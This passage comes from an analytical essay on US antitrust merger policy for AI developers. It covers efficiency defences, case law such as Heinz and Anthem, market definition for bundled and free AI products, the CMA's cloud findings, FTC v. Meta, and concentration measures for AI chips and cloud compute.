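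Faster reviews would address much of ACT's complaint without changing the thresholds. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports that the Justice Department has introduced a model timing agreement meant to focus investigations on the main issues early. The department also now offers a targeted version of its demand for further information, which lawyers at Paul Weiss describe as friendlier to business in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

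### Why one large developer might be cheaper

The argument for scale begins with the difference between training a model and running it. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays however many customers it wins. If training costs *F*, each unit of use costs *c* and customers use *Q* units, the average cost is

*c* + *F* / *Q*.

A model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit to run has an average cost of $3 per unit if customers use 500 million units, and $2 if they use a billion. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate from *The Economist* that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and noted that a single answer cost little. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. They wrote that, considering production costs alone, it would be wasteful for several companies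 to train large models for the same tasks. Because a single producer would have great power over its customers, they still wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and they suggested that regulators might need to treat leading developers like public utilities.

Their expectation of a small group of leading firms has held up well. No single firm has taken over, although training costs have risen far above the 2023 level. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the main frontier developers in their account, still lead, though Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among business customers despite OpenAI's early advantage. However, doubling the number of users now saves less than the 2023 analysis suggested. Training is still very expensive, but running costs are no longer minor, because since late 2024 developers have sold models that work through long chains of reasoning before they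 answer, which takes much more computing per request.

Vipra and Korinek also thought that a concentrated market might reduce the pressure to release unsafe models early. The agencies would probably give this benefit no weight in a merger case. In 1982 the Justice Department said that using concerns other than competition in antitrust analysis was generally inconsistent with the antitrust laws.

### Williamson's trade-off

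A merger can both save money and raise prices. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson worked out how to compare the two effects.

Suppose competing firms sell 100 units at $100 each, which is exactly what each unit costs to make. A merger cuts the cost to $95 but lets the new firm charge $110, and customers buy only 90 units. The merger has three effects:

- **A transfer of $900.** Customers pay $10 more for each of the 90 units they still buy. The firm gains what they lose.
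- **A loss of $50.** Customers no longer buy ten units that were worth more to them than they cost to make, by $5 on average.
- **A saving of $450.** The firm saves $5 on each of the 90 units it makes.

Society as a whole gains $400, but customers lose $950. A cost saving of only 56 cents per unit would have offset the $50 loss. Williamson argued that modest savings can outweigh the harm from a fairly large price rise if the transfer from customers to the firm does not count as harm.

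The result is less favourable when firms already charge more than their costs, as AI developers do when they price above the cost of running a model. If each unit had cost $80 before the merger and $75 after it, the ten lost sales would have been worth an average of $25 more than their cost, so the loss would be $250 instead of $50. Society's gain would fall to $200. The example also leaves out any effect on innovation, which could easily matter more than either figure.

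US merger policy has not adopted Williamson's calculation. The agencies ask whether savings would protect customers or competition in the affected market, so a merger like this one would fail their test even though it increases total wealth.

### How the agencies came to consider efficiencies

The Justice Department was still very sceptical of efficiency claims in 1982, although people often credit that year's merger guidelines with creating an efficiency defence. In 2002 Charles James, then head of the Antitrust Division, listed deep scepticism about efficiencies among the features of merger policy before 1982. Under the 1982 guidelines, however, the Department would still consider a claim of specific efficiencies only in "extraordinary cases", because such claims are much easier to make than to prove. It required clear and convincing evidence of substantial savings that the firms could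 not have achieved as quickly by growing or through a less harmful merger. Even then, it would use the savings only to decide an otherwise close case.

The savings also had to come from methods or a scale of production that at least one firm in the industry already had. Two developers merging to carry out the largest training run in history would have failed this condition. The Department expected its thresholds to allow most mergers, so firms could usually achieve their savings without having to prove them.

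The larger change came in 1984, when the Justice Department stopped limiting efficiency claims to extraordinary cases. It still required clear and convincing evidence, but would now consider significant net efficiencies when deciding whether to challenge a merger. It accepted a wider range of savings, including lower overheads, though it thought these would be hard to demonstrate. It also required larger savings from mergers that looked more dangerous to competition.

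In April 1997 the two agencies rewrote the efficiencies section of their joint guidelines. They counted only savings that they could verify by reasonable means and that were merger-specific, meaning unlikely to be achieved without the merger or another equally harmful step. Savings from a harmful cut in output or service did not count. The savings also had to be large enough to reverse the merger's likely harm to customers in the affected market, for example by preventing a price rise. The agencies added that efficiencies almost never justify a merger that creates a near-monopoly.

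Several details of the 1997 text matter for AI. The agencies considered savings in research and development potentially large but hard to verify, and warned that the savings might come from doing less research. They gave less weight to delayed benefits, and if a merger only brought a benefit forward, they counted only the time gained. In the 2010 guidelines, the agencies kept this general approach but recognised that savings in fixed costs can help customers in the longer run, for instance by making new products cheaper to introduce.

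The 2023 guidelines are less favourable to claims that a merger brings benefits. The agencies quote the Supreme Court's 1967 statement that possible economies are no defence to an illegal merger. They still consider merger-specific and verifiable benefits, but these must prevent the threatened loss of competition within a short time. They disregard benefits that help only the merging firms or that come from worse terms for suppliers or workers. Asker, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, observe that the new text seems to treat cost reductions and quality improvements differently. That could matter a great deal to companies that promise a better model instead of a cheaper one.

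Bolema goes too far when he writes that the agencies are now free to ignore benefits to consumers. The 2023 draft guidelines would have stopped them from considering benefits that supported a trend toward concentration, but the agencies removed this rule from the final text, as the GW Competition & Innovation Lab (2024) points out. According to PYMNTS, they also narrowed a statement that the law favors internal growth to cover only concentrated markets. The market for frontier models would probably count as concentrated.

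European policy is moving the other way. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft of April 30 gives more weight to scale and innovation and suggests that the Commission will be more willing to accept efficiencies. ACT welcomes the draft's special protection for some purchases of start-ups, but complains that the protection excludes the large platforms that Europe has designated as gatekeepers.

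### Heinz and Anthem

Courts have mostly been sceptical too. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington considered Heinz's plan to buy Beech-Nut, a rival maker of baby food. Gerber had about 65 percent of the US market, Heinz 17 and Beech-Nut 15. The merger would have raised the HHI by 510 points from an already very high 4,775. Heinz argued that combining its efficient, underused factory with Beech-Nut's better recipes would finally let it compete properly with Gerber. The trial judge accepted this argument and refused to stop the deal.

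The appeals court reversed the decision. It held that a merger in such a concentrated market required proof of extraordinary efficiencies. Heinz had claimed a 43 percent saving, but this applied only to one part of Beech-Nut's manufacturing costs. The court also saw no reason why Heinz could not improve its recipes by spending more on product development. Two smaller AI developers would face the same objections if they wanted to combine one firm's computing capacity with the other's research to challenge a leader.

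In 2017, the health insurers Anthem and Cigna argued before the same court that their merger would save customers about $2.4 billion a year in medical costs, largely because Cigna's customers would get the lower rates that Anthem had negotiated with doctors and hospitals. The majority doubted that the law allows an efficiency defence, given the Supreme Court's statement in 1967, but did not need to decide. It held that the insurers had not shown that the savings required a merger, or that they were large enough and likely to reach customers.

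Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented because he thought modern merger law required courts to consider efficiencies, and that the evidence showed the savings would reach employers who bought insurance. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, which has not ruled on the efficiencies defence since the 1960s, so the defence could become stronger if a suitable case reached the Court. So far, efficiencies have helped mainly as part of a wider defence, as in the T-Mobile and Sprint merger.

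### Two developers that pool their training runs

Suppose two frontier developers each spend $5 billion a year on training. They propose to merge and train one model, saving $5 billion a year. The saving is plausible. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, mainly to avoid duplicating work, according to Vipra and Korinek. But Google already owned both groups, whereas the two developers compete for customers.

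The merging firms could probably verify the saving in training costs from budgets and contracts. They would find it harder to prove that spending the full $10 billion on one larger run would produce a much better product. Scaling research has found that a model's performance improves fairly predictably with more compute, but this does not show how much customers would value the improvement.

The larger problem is that a saving in fixed costs may not lower prices. The profit from a model is

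(*P* − *c*) × *Q* − *F*,

where *P* is the price and *Q* depends on it. The firm pays *F* whatever price it charges, so reducing *F* raises profit without changing the most profitable price. The merger itself, meanwhile, gives the firm a reason to charge more. Suppose each developer charges $10 for a certain amount of use that costs $4 to supply, and a quarter of the customers who leave one developer go to the other. After the merger, the firm keeps its $6 margin on that quarter, so it loses less by raising prices. To remove this incentive, its running cost would have to fall by half, to $2. The margin would then be $8, and a quarter of it would equal the $2 saving. Sharing a training run might not reduce the running cost at all.

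Customers could still benefit later. Cheaper training might let the merged firm release models more often or attempt projects that neither developer could afford alone. But the agencies discount delayed benefits, and in AI it's especially hard to predict how a company will use its savings several years from now. The rapid change that ACT describes makes both market shares and promises of future benefits less reliable.

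Pooling also removes an independent attempt to make progress. If each developer's run has a 50 percent chance of producing a major advance, and the two chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. A single pooled run would need more than a 75 percent chance of success to leave customers better off. If both developers planned to use nearly the same methods, their runs would tend to succeed or fail together, and the second would add less. The agencies might therefore want to see the developers' research plans as well as their costs.

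The developers would also have to show that they need a merger to get enough computing power. This has become harder to show as cloud providers have signed large contracts with developers outside their original partnerships. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A developer that can rent what it needs gains scale without removing a competitor. If chips were so scarce that it would have to wait a year, the merger's benefit would be getting the computing power a year sooner. ACT would reasonably answer that a year can decide which AI developers survive, but the merging firms would need evidence of an actual shortage, not just high prices.

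They could also train a model jointly and sell it separately. This would save the same training costs while keeping some competition for customers, though it too would replace two independent training runs with one. The legal rules for such projects are unclear. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the old text did not address technologies such as AI. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines and acknowledged that joint ventures can support investment in innovation and reduce costs. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, replied that the old protection for joint research was too narrow and that new guidance should focus on competition over time.

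Under the 1997 standard, a merger could fail the test only if an alternative was practical, not merely theoretical. Merging developers can reasonably argue that joint training is not practical, because companies may hesitate to spend billions on a project whose legality they cannot judge. Clear rules for joint training would weaken that argument.

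## Defining a market when products are bundled and prices are not observed

Arguments about savings, new entrants and lost competitors all depend on first deciding which products belong in the market. This is unusually hard in AI because the standard test starts from a price, and many AI customers pay a price that outsiders cannot see or pay no money. Sellers also bundle AI tools with office software and cloud services, so even an itemised bill may not show what the customer paid for the AI.

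### The hypothetical monopolist test and the critical loss

The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 guidelines, lists several ways to identify a market. The most formal is the hypothetical monopolist test, whose outline has changed little since 1982. The agencies widen a trial group of products until a sole seller of the whole group would probably raise the price of at least one of them by a small but significant and lasting amount, usually 5 percent, assuming the terms for all other products stay the same. Antitrust lawyers call this increase a SSNIP. For a merger between two developers of frontier models, the first trial group might be the models that businesses rent from their developers.

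Suppose the developers charge $10 for a unit of use that costs $4 to supply, and sell 1,000 units between them. They earn $6,000 above their running costs. If a single owner raised the price to $10.50, it would earn $6.50 per unit and still make about $6,000 if sales fell by 77 units, or 7.7 percent. If 150 units would move to open-weight models that customers run themselves, the price rise would reduce the owner's earnings, and those models belong in the group too.

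Economists call the break-even figure the critical loss. If *X* is the price rise and *M* is the original margin, both as percentages of the original price, the owner breaks even when it loses the fraction

*X* / (*X* + *M*)

of its sales. The table applies this formula to a 5 percent rise. The last column shows how many sales an independent seller would lose if it raised only its own price by 5 percent, assuming that it had already chosen its most profitable price.

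| Margin before the rise | Critical loss | Loss for one seller acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

Merging firms with high margins often point to the middle column. They argue that the market must be broad if losing little more than 5 percent of sales would make a price rise unprofitable. The agencies reply that high margins normally mean customers are not very sensitive to price, so the actual loss would also be small.

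The last column makes their reply more precise. The hypothetical monopolist loses fewer sales than a seller acting alone, because some customers who give up one product choose another in the same group. The agencies call the share who do so the recapture rate. If the products have the same price and margin, the monopolist breaks even when the recapture rate also equals *X* / (*X* + *M*). At a 90 percent margin, it breaks even if only about one in nineteen departing customers chooses another product in the group.

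With margins typical of software, very narrow markets can therefore pass the test. Two coding models could form a market even if most people who left one did not switch to the other. The agencies accept this because they believe markets can overlap. For example, they say that a merger creating a world monopoly in food would harm competition in food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and "premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies".

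The break-even formula is slightly too generous, because a monopolist that would break even at a 5 percent price rise might earn more from a rise of only 2 percent. If demand is linear, the most profitable rise is at least 5 percent only when the loss is no more than *X* / (2*X* + *M*), which is 7.1 percent at a 60 percent margin. The 5 percent figure also doesn't measure harm from the merger itself. The agencies point out that a merger within a properly defined market can be illegal even if they expect it to raise prices by much less.

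To run this calculation for AI, the agencies would need the current price, the cost of serving one more request, the number of customers who would leave, and the terms customers would get without the merger.

The cost depends on how fully a developer uses its chips and on what it privately agreed to pay for them. Some subscriptions may sell below their running cost, and the formula does not work for those. With a margin of −10 percent, a 5 percent price rise halves the loss on each unit. The price rise improves short-term results however many customers leave, so any group of products would pass the test.

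Economists usually study past price changes to estimate how many customers would leave if prices rose. AI developers often change their prices when they release a new model, which makes it hard to separate customers' reaction to the price from their reaction to the model.

Falling prices complicate the comparison with what would happen without the merger. Suppose a service costs $100 today and would cost $60 next year if the firms stayed independent. A monopolist that charged $63 next year would have imposed a 5 percent increase, although customers would see the price fall by more than a third. The agencies account for this by using expected future terms as the starting point, but nobody can observe the $60 price.

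### Why the price of AI is hard to see

Large customers negotiate terms that can be far from the published ones. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. At that price, the 5 percent increase commonly used to define a market would be five cents. Antitrust investigators can demand private contracts, but they would need them from competing developers as well as the merging firms, and would have to compare deals that differ in length, volume and support.

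Cloud customers often sign committed spend agreements. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines these as agreements in which the customer commits to spend a minimum amount across all of a provider's cloud services over several years and gets a percentage off its bill (quoted in Kaur, *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*).

Suppose a customer buys services with a list price of $10 million at a 10 percent discount, so it pays $9 million. If it committed to only $8 million, the discount would be 5 percent and it would pay $7.6 million. Moving work with a list price of $2 million to another provider therefore saves it only $1.4 million, and a competitor has to charge less than that to win the work on price. At the average discount, the same work is priced at $1.8 million. A 5 percent price increase is therefore $100,000, $90,000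 or $70,000, depending on whether it is measured from the list price, the average discounted price or the price a competitor has to beat.

Start-ups may pay for computing with credits instead of cash. In 2025 Google offered some AI start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credits. A company still using its credits would barely notice a small price rise, but it might look for another provider once the credits ran out. Revenue figures would also understate how much computing the company used while it had credits.

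Payments in shares are even harder to value. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with a very large number of AI chips. It also gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the project and AMD's share price reached certain targets. The real price of the chips was the invoiced price minus the value of the warrants, which depended on how AMD's shares would perform over several years.

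Cloud providers that invest in their customers create a similar problem. If a provider pays $1 billion for shares worth $700 million and receives a $1 billion order for compute in return, it has in effect given the customer a 30 percent discount. But if the estimate of the shares' value could be off by $100 million in either direction, that error would be twice as large as a 5 percent increase in the price of the order.

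Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for free, and a 5 percent increase in a price of zero is still zero. These users still give something in return, such as data or attention. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026. A provider can also make a free service worse by tightening limits on use or switching to a weaker model.

Business customers increasingly get AI as part of their office software. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its standard business plans. The price of a popular plan rose from $12 to $14 per user per month, while the assistant had previously cost $20 extra. The price of the AI could be measured as either the $2 increase or the earlier $20 charge.

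Even published prices can be misleading. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text, and reasoning models also use tokens for work the customer never sees. In the hypothetical comparison below, the model with the lower token price costs more per finished task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $15 | $5 |
| Tokens used per attempt | 200,000 | 800,000 |
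| Cost per attempt | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 80% |
| Average cost per finished task | $3.33 | $5.00 |

A developer could cut its token price by 10 percent and release a model that uses 20 percent more tokens for the same work. The cost of each attempt would rise by 8 percent, more than a SSNIP, while the published price fell.

### What British regulators found about discounts and switching

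Some of the best public evidence on how these terms affect customers comes from Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, first set out the concern in its *Cloud services market study final report*. It found that committed spend discounts can reduce customers' costs, but that their structure can encourage a customer to buy all or most of its cloud services from one provider.

The CMA then carried out a full investigation and concluded in its *Summary of final decision* (July 31, 2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of British customers' spending. Less than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025).

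So little switching seems to imply that a hypothetical monopolist could easily raise prices. Even if a 5 percent price increase tripled the switching rate, the loss would be well below 7.7 percent, the critical loss at a 60 percent margin. Some of those customers would also be moving between AWS, Microsoft and Google, so a single owner of all three would keep them.

But the comparison leaves out customers who stay with a provider and put their next project elsewhere. Growing companies may do this often, and AI projects are frequently new. The switching rate also reflects decisions at existing prices, so it does not directly measure how customers would react to a price increase. It is good evidence that existing customers are hard to move, but weaker evidence about competition for new AI work.

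Asking customers does not fully solve the problem. For *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees*, the CMA asked large customers whether they had switched or considered switching, and what commercial or technical obstacles they had met. Egress fees are charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud. The CMA thought some customers might not single out these fees, even if the fees had affected their behaviour, because they faced other barriers too.

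The investigation also showed how a bundle can distort prices in a neighbouring market. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes how Microsoft charged AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charged customers who used that software on its own cloud. Part of what a customer pays AWS may therefore be for a Microsoft licence, and if the price of that licence rises, AWS looks more expensive even though its price for computing hasn't changed.

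Switching may become easier. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who move to another provider, for at least 180 days from the decision to switch. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. If it is right, past switching rates will understate how many customers would leave after a future price rise, and markets that look narrow today could broaden.

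Discounts that cover many products are likely to outlast switching charges, which European Union law will abolish from 2027. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that the law does not address how large providers bundle cloud computing with other services. The CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records an October 16 proposal to give Microsoft strategic market status for that software, which would allow the CMA to impose rules on the company's conduct.

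### How much of a bundle is AI?

An example shows how much can depend on the price assigned to one part of a bundle. A company sells an office suite for $40, an AI tool for $30, or both for $60. All 100 of its customers buy the bundle. Thirty other companies sell only AI tools and earn $200 each. The first company then buys one of the thirty.

To calculate shares of the market for AI tools, the agencies have to decide how much of each $60 payment was for AI. They could use the $20 a customer pays to add the tool to the suite, or the $30 the tool costs by itself. They could also divide the $60 in proportion to the separate prices of the suite and the tool, which gives $25.71 for the tool.

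| Value of the AI tool | Buyer's AI revenue | Buyer's share | Merged share | Change in HHI | HHI after merger | Presumed unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $2,000 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 125 | 938 | No |
| $25.71 | $2,571 | 30.0% | 32.3% | 140 | 1,203 | Yes |
| $30.00 | $3,000 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 148 | 1,407 | Yes |

The index stays far below 1,800 in every row, so the result depends on whether the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market. Its share exceeds 30 percent if the agencies value the tool at more than about $22.86, even though the products, the customers and the amount they pay are the same in every row.

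There is a reasonable case for pricing the AI tool at $20. A customer that already wants the suite can add the tool for that amount, so another AI seller has to beat $20 to win the sale. But a customer that mainly wants the tool would pay $30 for it and another $30 to add the suite. The two add-on prices total $50, which leaves $10 of the $60 bundle price that does not clearly belong to either product.

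The $20 figure is also easy to change. If the company raised the price of the suite alone to $45 and left the bundle at $60, the tool's implied price would fall to $15 and the merged share to 22.7 percent, even though every customer in the example would pay the same as before. If the company stopped selling the suite alone, as Google did when it added Gemini to its business plans, there would be no current price to subtract.

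The choice affects the boundaries of the market as well as the shares. A 5 percent increase in the price of the bundle is $3, which is 15 percent of the price of a $20 tool. Customers might accept a 5 percent increase in the price of the tool, or $1, but switch to a competing product if the increase were $3.

### What the 2023 guidelines offer in place of a price

In 2023 the agencies expanded their guidance on products without a clear price and dropped some older limits on how narrowly they could draw a market. One was the circle principle, which required a market containing products A and B to include any product that was a closer substitute for A than B was. A market with ChatGPT and Claude would have had to include Gemini if ChatGPT's users saw Gemini as the closer alternative. *An Overview of Market Definition in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), by the economics consultancy Secretariat,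 warns that removing the principle could lead to narrower markets. Jonathan Jacobson, who traces market definition through every version of the guidelines, thinks the hypothetical monopolist test gave the agencies valuable consistency starting in 1982, and that this seemed to end in 2023.

The new guidance gives the agencies more ways to analyse AI. For free products, the most direct is to consider worse terms instead of a higher price. According to ProMarket, a competition policy publication, the 2023 text explicitly widened the SSNIP to cover other changes that hurt customers, including lower quality, fewer features, less investment in capacity and less effort to innovate.

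This approach works when quality can be measured in a natural unit. If a free chatbot cuts its daily limit from 40 messages to 38, that is a 5 percent reduction, and the agencies could study how many people leave. But the approach fails when several things change at once. If the developer also introduces a better model, nobody can objectively calculate whether the service is 5 percent worse.

The agencies can also work out an implicit price. Their example is an oil pipeline whose owner buys oil at one end and sells it at the other, where the difference is the implicit price of transport. Similarly, a company that sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and pays a developer $14 for the model behind it has an implicit price of $6. A 5 percent SSNIP would then be 30 cents, rather than the dollar it would be on the full $20. This method works well for a firm that buys its model, but it doesn't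 help with an office software company that develops its own, because there is no purchase price to subtract.

A third option is to treat the bundle as the product. The agencies may define a market that contains only bundles, even if separate products compete strongly with them. This avoids dividing the $60, and it would suit a merger between two companies that sell office suites with AI. In the earlier example, however, the thirty companies that sell only AI tools would be outside the market, so buying one of them would add nothing to the index and the agencies' case would fail.

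Cluster markets combine products that are not substitutes but face similar competition. Hospitals are the usual example, since a heart operation cannot replace a hip operation but the same hospitals often provide both. The agencies could similarly combine coding, translation and customer service into one market for general AI models. This would be convenient if the same developers had similar shares in each. If they didn't, the average could hide a merger's effect on one of them. Suppose coding accounts for a tenth of sales in the cluster, and two developers each have 30 percent of coding sales and 2 percent of the rest. Their merger would add 1,800 points to the Herfindahl index for coding but only 46 for the cluster.

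The agencies can also define markets for one-stop shops, where customers value buying many things from one seller. Supermarkets are the standard case. The large cloud platforms fit quite well, because they sell models from many developers alongside storage, databases and security. Such a market would be useful if two platforms merged. But if a platform bought a developer that sells only its own models, the agencies would have to include specialist sellers in the market to measure any overlap.

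The agencies may also define a market around customers whom a merged firm could charge more than others, and this approach probably suits large AI customers best. Usually, the seller must be able to offer those customers different terms, and they must not be able to avoid those terms by buying through someone else. Developers that negotiate with each business meet the first condition, and they can often meet the second by forbidding resale. A bank that is allowed to use only models with approved data protection has fewer choices than a student, and a market defined around banks could reflect that.

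When firms negotiate every contract, a market can be as small as one customer. The current supplier then has a share of 100 percent and every other bidder has none. If the bidders in second and third place merged, the Herfindahl index would not change, although the customer would lose an important alternative. The agencies can reduce this problem by grouping similar customers.

Agencies and courts can also rely on practical indicia, the signs of a separate market that the Supreme Court listed in *Brown Shoe* (1962). These include whether the industry recognises the market as separate, and whether the products have unusual features, distinct customers or distinct prices. Much of this evidence comes from companies' ordinary documents and does not require an exact price. For example, an AI developer might compare its models with those of the same three competitors in internal reports every month.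 But industry labels can be vague or out of date. People in the industry talk about "frontier models" without agreeing on how good a model must be to count as one.

The agencies may identify a market from direct evidence that the merging firms compete, even if they can describe its boundaries only broadly. They may also define a market around products that do not exist yet. Both options depend little on prices and could be valuable in AI, but neither gives the agencies the total sales they need to calculate an HHI. They are therefore often less useful for establishing the structural presumption than methods that rely more on prices.

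### The Cellophane fallacy

Even an observed price can be the wrong starting point for defining a market. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont did not have a monopoly in cellophane. Du Pont made almost three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping, and the Court found that buyers treated other wrapping materials as substitutes. Critics replied that a monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so customers' willingness to switch at the current price does not prove that the firm lacks a monopoly. Economists call the mistake of treating it as proof the Cellophane fallacy.

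Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and the number of units sold equals 100 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist earns the most by charging $60, at which it sells 40 units and makes $1,600. If it raised the price by 5 percent, to $63, it would sell 37 units and make $1,591. Someone who started the test at $60 would conclude that the product is not a market by itself. But with strong competition the price would be close to $20, and a monopolist would profit from raising it from $20 to $21, so a test that started from that price would show that the product is a market.

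In most merger cases the agencies ask whether the deal would make competition worse than it is now, so current prices are a sensible starting point. They may use a more competitive price when they ask whether one of the firms is already dominant. This could matter for AI chips because Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after direct production costs. Even if some customers respond to its prices by trying Google's chips, those chips might not be close substitutes at a lower Nvidia price.

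AI subscriptions may create the opposite error. Suppose a chatbot costs $25 a month to provide and sells for $20 because its developer wants to grow. Few customers might leave if the price rose to $21, which suggests a narrow market. At a sustainable price of $30, many might switch to the assistant in their office software. The guidelines allow the agencies to start from the higher price if they expect the developer to charge it without the merger, but they would need good evidence of the developer's plans.

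### How a court handled a free product

The most detailed recent ruling on these problems is *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The FTC accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for keeping up with friends and family. Meta argued that TikTok and YouTube also competed with them. After a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

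Because the apps were free, Boasberg applied the hypothetical monopolist test to quality instead of price. He considered whether a firm that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would maximise its profit by making them about 5 percent worse than they would be with competition. He acknowledged that no evidence measured this directly, so he relied on evidence of how people moved between apps.

He gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid a random group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They reduced it by about two-thirds. For each app, List divided its share of the freed time by its share of the time people had already been spending. A ratio above 1 meant that people were choosing the app as a replacement, not just carrying on with their usual habits. For those paid to avoid Instagram,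 the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook, 2.1 for Snapchat and about 1 for nearly everything else.

People also spent more time on Facebook and Instagram when TikTok was unavailable. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, people there were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while Facebook use had not changed in a comparison group built from other countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, time on Instagram rose by 58 or 72 percent, depending on the measure.

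Boasberg admitted that none of this was a true SSNIP test, since a ban removes a product instead of making it slightly worse. Such evidence shows people's second choice but not how many would leave after a small change. He thought the effects were large enough to make up for this limitation. He also noted that Meta had spent around $4 billion in a year on Reels, which competes with TikTok's short videos. The FTC had presented no measurements of its own on switching between apps, which made his decision easier.

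The FTC tried to show that Meta had lowered the quality of its apps by displaying more advertisements. Boasberg replied that the advertisements had become more relevant and that the apps had gained many features. When Meta removed all advertisements for some Facebook users, they spent only 7 percent more time on Facebook. A dispute about advertising in a free chatbot would probably involve the same arguments.

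The FTC also failed to define the market around particular users. It argued that people who cared most about their friends' posts had no alternative and therefore saw more ads. But everyone received the same features, and the number of ads did not vary consistently with the amount of content from friends. A new Facebook page that displayed only friends' posts had no ads. The agencies could have more success in AI, where developers openly give different customers different limits, models and prices.

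The FTC did better on industry recognition. Boasberg accepted that people in the industry largely saw Meta's apps as a different kind of platform from TikTok and YouTube, but he gave more weight to what users did. By 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

One of his arguments about the Cellophane fallacy is close to circular. He wrote that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopoly, which the FTC had not proved, but courts define markets partly to find out whether a firm is a monopoly. He had a better argument in Meta's estimate that Facebook users who adopted TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 percent less, a much larger effect than advertisements could explain.

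The changing market hurt the FTC most. Boasberg accepted that a separate market for friends and family might have existed when the agency approved the purchases, or when it sued in 2020, but he held that the FTC had to prove a monopoly at the time of the trial. A Section 7 case against a proposed AI merger would not have this difficulty, because the judge would be deciding about the near future, but an FTC challenge to an AI deal several years after it closed might. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case, so the ruling may not stand.

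Boasberg measured market shares mainly by the time people spent on each app. Meta's share was about 30 percent if the market included both TikTok and YouTube, and 54 percent, by the FTC's figures, if YouTube was left out. He considered even 54 percent too high, because courts must place each product entirely inside or outside the market, although competition is a matter of degree. He reasoned that if a strong competitor is just outside the market, a judge should treat the shares inside it as overstated. Merging AI companies could use the same reasoning to rebut the structural presumption whenever the agencies leave out open-weight models or the assistants built into office software.

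## What the index shows for chips, cloud compute and frontier models

Boasberg had to decide what to count as well as which apps to include, and he counted minutes of use because the apps were free. AI companies' shares likewise depend on whether one counts revenue, chips, users or the text their models process. The Herfindahl index for AI chips is far above the agencies' line of 1,800 on every plausible measure. The index for cloud compute is only about 1,360 if one counts worldwide revenue. The index for frontier models is probably above 1,800, but the companies' positions vary widely by measure.

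### What the agencies may count

In 1982 the Justice Department said it could calculate market shares from dollar sales, units sold, production capacity or, for natural resources, reserves. It expected that in many cases the available data would determine which measure it used. Otherwise, it would use the measure that best indicated the merger's likely effect on market power.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration*, section 4.4 of the 2023 guidelines, explains when each measure is useful. The last column below adds a possible use in AI.

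| Measure | When it is useful | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Figures are easy to obtain and reflect how attractive a product is to customers | Business contracts for models |
| Units sold | One unit of a cheap product can replace one unit of an expensive product | Low-priced open-weight models |
| Revenue from new customers | Customers sign long contracts, find switching costly or rarely reconsider | Cloud compute |
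| Capacity | Products are much alike, and a firm matters mainly because it can expand quickly | Rented chips |
| Number of users or frequency of use | Customers pay little or nothing | Free chatbots |

The agencies can use several measures of market share in one case. They normally calculate shares for firms that already supply the market, but they also treat a firm that has committed to entering soon as a participant. A chip start-up about to launch its first product can therefore count as a participant even though it has no market share.

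In 1982 the Department also suggested calculating market shares under each reasonable assumption when a question was close, such as whether to include a factory that could easily switch to making the product. It advised taking into account how close the question was. AI raises so many close questions that a single index figure is rarely enough.

### AI chips with and without captive output

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. Chips that a firm produces for its own use are called captive output, and Nvidia's share depends heavily on how the agencies treat them.

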